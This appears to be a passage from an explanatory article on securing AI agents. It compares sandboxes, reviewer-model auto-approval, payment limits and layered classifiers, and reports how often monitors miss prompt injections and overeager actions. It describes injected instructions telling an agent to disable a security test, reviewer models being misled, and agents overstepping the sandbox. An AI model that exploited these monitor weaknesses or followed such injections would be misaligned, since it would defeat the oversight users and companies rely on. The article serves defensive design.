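A developer who is present can approve an agent's actions, but the agent makes far more requests than the developer has attention to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in Codex, its coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the developer under manual approval. Instead, a separate model reviewed them and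 denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the developer about the other three.

Most of the saving came from the sandbox, which is a fixed limit. Anthropic similarly cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% by adding a sandbox. Most security controls take up the user's time, but a sandbox can save time because mistakes inside it do less damage, so fewer actions need to be checked.

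The reviewing model isn't accurate enough to replace the sandbox. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% of injections when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. Testers also found ways to mislead the model into approving commands. OpenAI (2026) requires its own developers to use the sandbox and gives them web search results from its own stored copies of pages.

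An agent isolated from untrusted text couldn't follow a project's setup file, so this deployment also needs a barrier between the agent's work and the live system. In an example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, an agent is fixing a bug when a file in the project tells it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may propose both changes, but the project's rules block them, and the agent has no permission to merge its own code. The human review that Anthropic still advises for high-stakes production changes belongs at this barrier. Reviewing those changes is a better use of a developer's attention than approving commands, because they are fairly rare and a sandbox can't undo them.

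### An assistant that reads email and web pages

Full isolation would remove much of the purpose of an email assistant, which is to deal with what other people write. Filters are a weak substitute. OpenAI says filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, and the email about restructuring materials described earlier worked in half of its tests.

OpenAI suggests looking for sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or opening a link. An attacker needs both, and an email assistant can't work without sources, so the controls have to go on the sinks.

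ChatGPT has a control of this kind called Safe Url, which checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Users get few of these requests because most attacks fail before this point. For email, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a simpler rule that lets the agent send messages only to approved recipients. This would stop the agent from sending the tax documents to a stranger, but not from sending a misleading reply to a colleague.

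Some limits on what an agent can read barely reduce the useful work it can do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance published in September 2026 by security specialists at AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation). They recommend applying the user's own access rights when the agent searches company records, before any results reach the model. An employee who can't open the salary files then can't get them through the agent, and neither can an attacker who hijacks it.

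### An unattended agent that moves money

A single payment can exceed $28,000, the amount at which the filter stopped being worthwhile in the example, and nobody is there at night to stop it. A classifier with even a small miss rate is therefore not enough by itself. But an invoice can usually wait a minute, or until morning, so checks that would be too slow for a coding agent are acceptable here.

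Fixed limits are the obvious choice. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (2026), Donald Kossmann of the payments company Chargebacks911 calls for spending limits, restrictions on suppliers, expiry dates and a way to revoke the agent's authority immediately. A limit of $5,000 per payment doesn't stop ten payments of $4,900, so the total needs a limit too. A list of approved suppliers doesn't help if the agent can change a supplier's account number in response to instructions in an email.

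An SC Media article sponsored by the security company Sophos describes a stricter arrangement called a sealed tool. The agent can choose the tool and fill in a few permitted values, while a separate program holds the credentials and makes the request. A sealed payment tool could accept only an invoice number and take the payee and amount from the company's approved records. A hijacked agent could then pay a real invoice early, but it couldn't pay the attacker unless the attacker had also got a false invoice approved. The article found no single project that offers the whole arrangement, so a company would have to build some of it.

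Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays simpler advice for individuals, which is to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If the account holds $2,000 and has no overdraft, *L* can't exceed $2,000 through that account, and the filter in the first example costs $400 a month, compared with $3,000 for isolation. Limiting the loss can therefore make an imperfect filter good enough.

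A person still has to decide on payments outside the limits. OpenAI's guide would let routine invoices go through but refer new commitments, such as subscription renewals, for approval. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* starts with a person making the final decision on every financial transaction. The company using the agent then relaxes this requirement for particular kinds of payment once records show that the agent's recommendations match people's decisions.

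That is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it takes a lot of data. Even 300 payments without a disagreement only rule out an error rate above about 1%. The records also provide little evidence about attacks if none occurred while the company was collecting them, and agreement means nothing if the reviewers were approving payments without checking them.

### What the published advice has in common

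OpenAI, AWS and Anthropic all recommend stricter controls where an action could do more harm, which is roughly what the cost comparison implies. OpenAI's guide also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system itself should enforce the spending limit, so that the limit holds however the agent reaches that system.

The SANS and AWS guidance says, "The model is never the control." It recommends that a policy engine check every tool call and refuse anything that no rule permits. It also recommends that a person review high-impact actions, however confident the classifier is. An attacker who has misled the agent may have misled the classifier too, which is a good reason to require review even when confidence is very high and a cost comparison alone might favor skipping it.

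Anthropic also considers what the user can judge. Claude Code started with approval prompts alone because many developers can read a shell command, and Anthropic added the sandbox only after users began paying less attention to the prompts. Since most office workers can't read shell commands, Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a virtual machine with limits that don't depend on the user's judgement.

This advice is more useful for ranking risks than for deciding how much work to give up. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies balance security against productivity but offers no way to measure the value of lost tasks. Refusing every unlisted action also requires someone to write and maintain the list of allowed actions. AWS sells tools for enforcing such rules, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them.

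### When layers fail together

All three companies recommend several layers of defence. The usual argument is that two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1%, but this is true only if their errors are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each check, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

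share that gets past both = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)]

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on agents' actions miss the same ones, using 560 actions that a defence should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. Both actually missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated errors.

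The correlation may arise because language models share blind spots, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of it to difficulty, depending on the method, so the cause remains unclear. The rules also had an advantage, because their developers had tuned or extended them on the collections that supplied 473 of the 560 actions. On the other 87, the rules missed 53%. No attacker adapted to the checks, though someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

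A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the groups of three judges had already stopped every additional action these rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions. But when Yang counted referrals to a person as misses, the list caught two or three actions that each group of judges had missed.

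In the first cost example, the filter lets through a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A second filter that is just as good, with unrelated errors, would cut the success rate from 1% to 0.2%. If it also costs $200 a month, it pays for itself once a successful attack costs more than $2,500. If its errors are correlated with the first filter's, so that it misses half of what the first one misses, as Yang's second judge did, the success rate falls only to 0.5% and the second filter pays for itself once a successful attack costs more than $4,000.

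False alarms also accumulate as safeguards are added. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older open model to stop users from getting harmful answers. One of them, a guard model, cut attack success from 74% to 3%, another cut it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. Together, the seven refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from their separate rates. The guard model also let 19% of attacks through when the researchers changed the style of attack. These rates are weak evidence about current agents, but a company with many layers should check whether some of them add false alarms without adding much protection.

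Layers of defence are most useful when they act at different points. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues formally that a defence at one layer gives no protection against an attack confined to another. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, checks on the user's wishes would all have failed, however many there were, but blocking the network destination or keeping the credentials out of reach would have worked.

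One security layer can also weaken another. The virtual machine that isolated Claude Cowork's agent from the rest of the computer also prevented companies' security software from inspecting what the agent was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Should fixed limits come first?

AWS argues that security should start with fixed controls outside the model, because nobody can get past them by manipulating the model. Willison agrees in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and trusts a sandbox much more than any protection that relies on AI. He returned to the point that August in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode.

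Trębacz and colleagues defend letting a model make more of the decision. They say Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that a model can consider whether the user asked for a deletion, while a fixed rule usually can't. They also argue that strict limits can make users less safe. Codex users who were tired of the restrictions turned them off or wrote very broad exceptions, as did many Claude Code users. SC Media's article, which favours fixed limits, also says that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents so much that the agents become useless.

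In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. OpenAI keeps the sandbox under its reviewing model, and Anthropic advises companies to contain the agent first and steer the model second. They disagree mainly about actions like the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox. A company can refuse them all, ask a person about each one, or let a model decide and accept some mistakes. For a developer whose code is backed up, letting the model decide is probably best. For large bank transfers, refusing is safer, because one wrong approval could outweigh the value of all the refused transfers.

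The case for classifiers is stronger if their excellent results in developers' tests hold up against real attackers. Fixed limits depend on people setting them correctly, which they don't always do. In the Claude Cowork upload described earlier, the failure was in a network proxy that Anthropic had built itself. The company corrected it with a narrower fixed limit, so that the proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

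AWS thinks specialised agents may eventually replace some fixed rules, because they could make better decisions than people managing many complicated rules. But it expects some limits to stay for the foreseeable future, however well an agent has performed, because the consequences of certain actions would be unacceptable.
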